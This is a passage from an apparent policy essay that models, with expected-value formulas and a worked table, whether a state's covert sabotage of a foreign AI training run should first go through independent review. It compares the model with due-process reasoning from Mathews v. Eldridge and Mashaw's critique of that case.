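- p be the chance that the project is as dangerous as Arvia fears;
- H be the harm that successful sabotage averts if it is;
- W be the harm that the operation does if it isn't;
- s be the chance that unreviewed sabotage succeeds;
- r be the share of mistaken operations that review prevents;
- c be the fall in the chance of success that review causes, through delay, leaks or a wrong refusal.

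The expected value of the operation is then:

- without review: p·s·H − (1−p)·W
- with review: p·(s−c)·H − (1−p)·(1−r)·W

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves (1−p)·r·W − p·c·H, so review pays when

(1−p)·r·W > p·c·H

The chance of success has dropped out, which helps because Arvia can only guess at it. Suppose that p is 0.2, that the panel stops half of all mistakes (r = 0.5), that a mistaken operation does 100 units of harm (W) and that review lowers the chance of success by five percentage points (c = 0.05). The left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40. The right side is 0.2 × 0.05 × H, or 0.01H. Review is therefore worthwhile unless H exceeds 4,000, meaning the feared disaster is more than forty times as bad as a mistaken operation.

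The open version can go into the same calculation. Suppose that unreviewed sabotage succeeds 40 per cent of the time and reviewed sabotage 35 per cent. Inspectors and a public answer from Belmora would prevent 90 per cent of mistakes, but the warning would cut the chance of success to 20 per cent. The expected values are:

| Harm averted (H) | Deniable | Reviewed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | −16 | 16 | 24 |
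| 2,000 | 80 | 100 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 720 | 660 | 392 |

The open version is best until H reaches about 1,070, the reviewed version from there to 4,000, and the deniable version above that. When H is 800, the deniable version does more harm than good on average, while the other two are worth carrying out. Review makes secret action worthwhile in this range, though officials often treat it as an obstacle.

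### Who supplies the numbers

All these results depend on estimates, and the agency that wants the operation would make most of them. Overconfident agencies need review most, but they are also the most likely to conclude that they can do without it. Suppose that H is 1,000 and the true p is 0.2, so that review is well worth having. If the agency believes that p is 0.8, it will calculate that review is no longer worthwhile once H exceeds 250, and will skip it.

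H is even harder to estimate. If Arvia's officials think the project could end in human extinction, they might set H at a million. With the other figures unchanged, review would be worthwhile only if p were below about one in a thousand. Few people could honestly promise that any very large training run had a lower chance of disaster than that, so officials who reasoned this way would hardly ever consult the panel.

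They would also be tempted to set W too low, because most of the damage from a mistake falls on foreigners, and the rest, such as lost trust and reprisals, comes later. If W were 500, review would be worthwhile until H reached 20,000. Reducing the delay could raise this limit as much. If the panel followed the case during the months the agency needs to gain access, its final decision might take a day. If that cut c to 0.01, the limit would again be 20,000.

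The share of mistakes that the panel catches depends on what it sees. If its members read only the agency's summary, they might stop one mistake in ten, and the limit would fall to 800. A government could then withhold evidence from its reviewers and correctly argue that they weren't worth waiting for. Somebody other than the agency should therefore set these figures, before any particular laboratory is under consideration. They could base p on the record of the agency's earlier forecasts.

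American courts weigh procedure in a similar way. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that officials could stop the payments without first holding a hearing. But according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, a claimant who won at a later hearing got all the missed payments back. The Belmoran company can't get its lost months back, and in the deniable version it wouldn't know it had anything to claim.

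In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Jerry Mashaw objected that the Court had concentrated on technique at the expense of value. The same objection applies to the formula for sabotage. It counts review as useful only when it prevents a mistake, so it gives no weight to explaining a correct operation. Yet the engineers would have a claim to an explanation either way. If that claim is a right, Arvia can't cancel it because doing so benefits other people, just as a court can't skip a defendant's trial because the evidence is strong and the trial would be expensive.

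A defender of the operation would answer that it is perverse to make a catastrophe even slightly more likely for the sake of someone's right to an explanation. I think this is a reasonable objection to some forms of review beforehand, such as a public hearing that would warn the laboratory, but a very weak one to disclosure afterwards. Once the run has failed beyond recovery and the engineer who helped is safe, telling her colleagues what happened barely reduces the chance of success. By then, the added risk that could have outweighed their right to an explanation is gone, however large H was.
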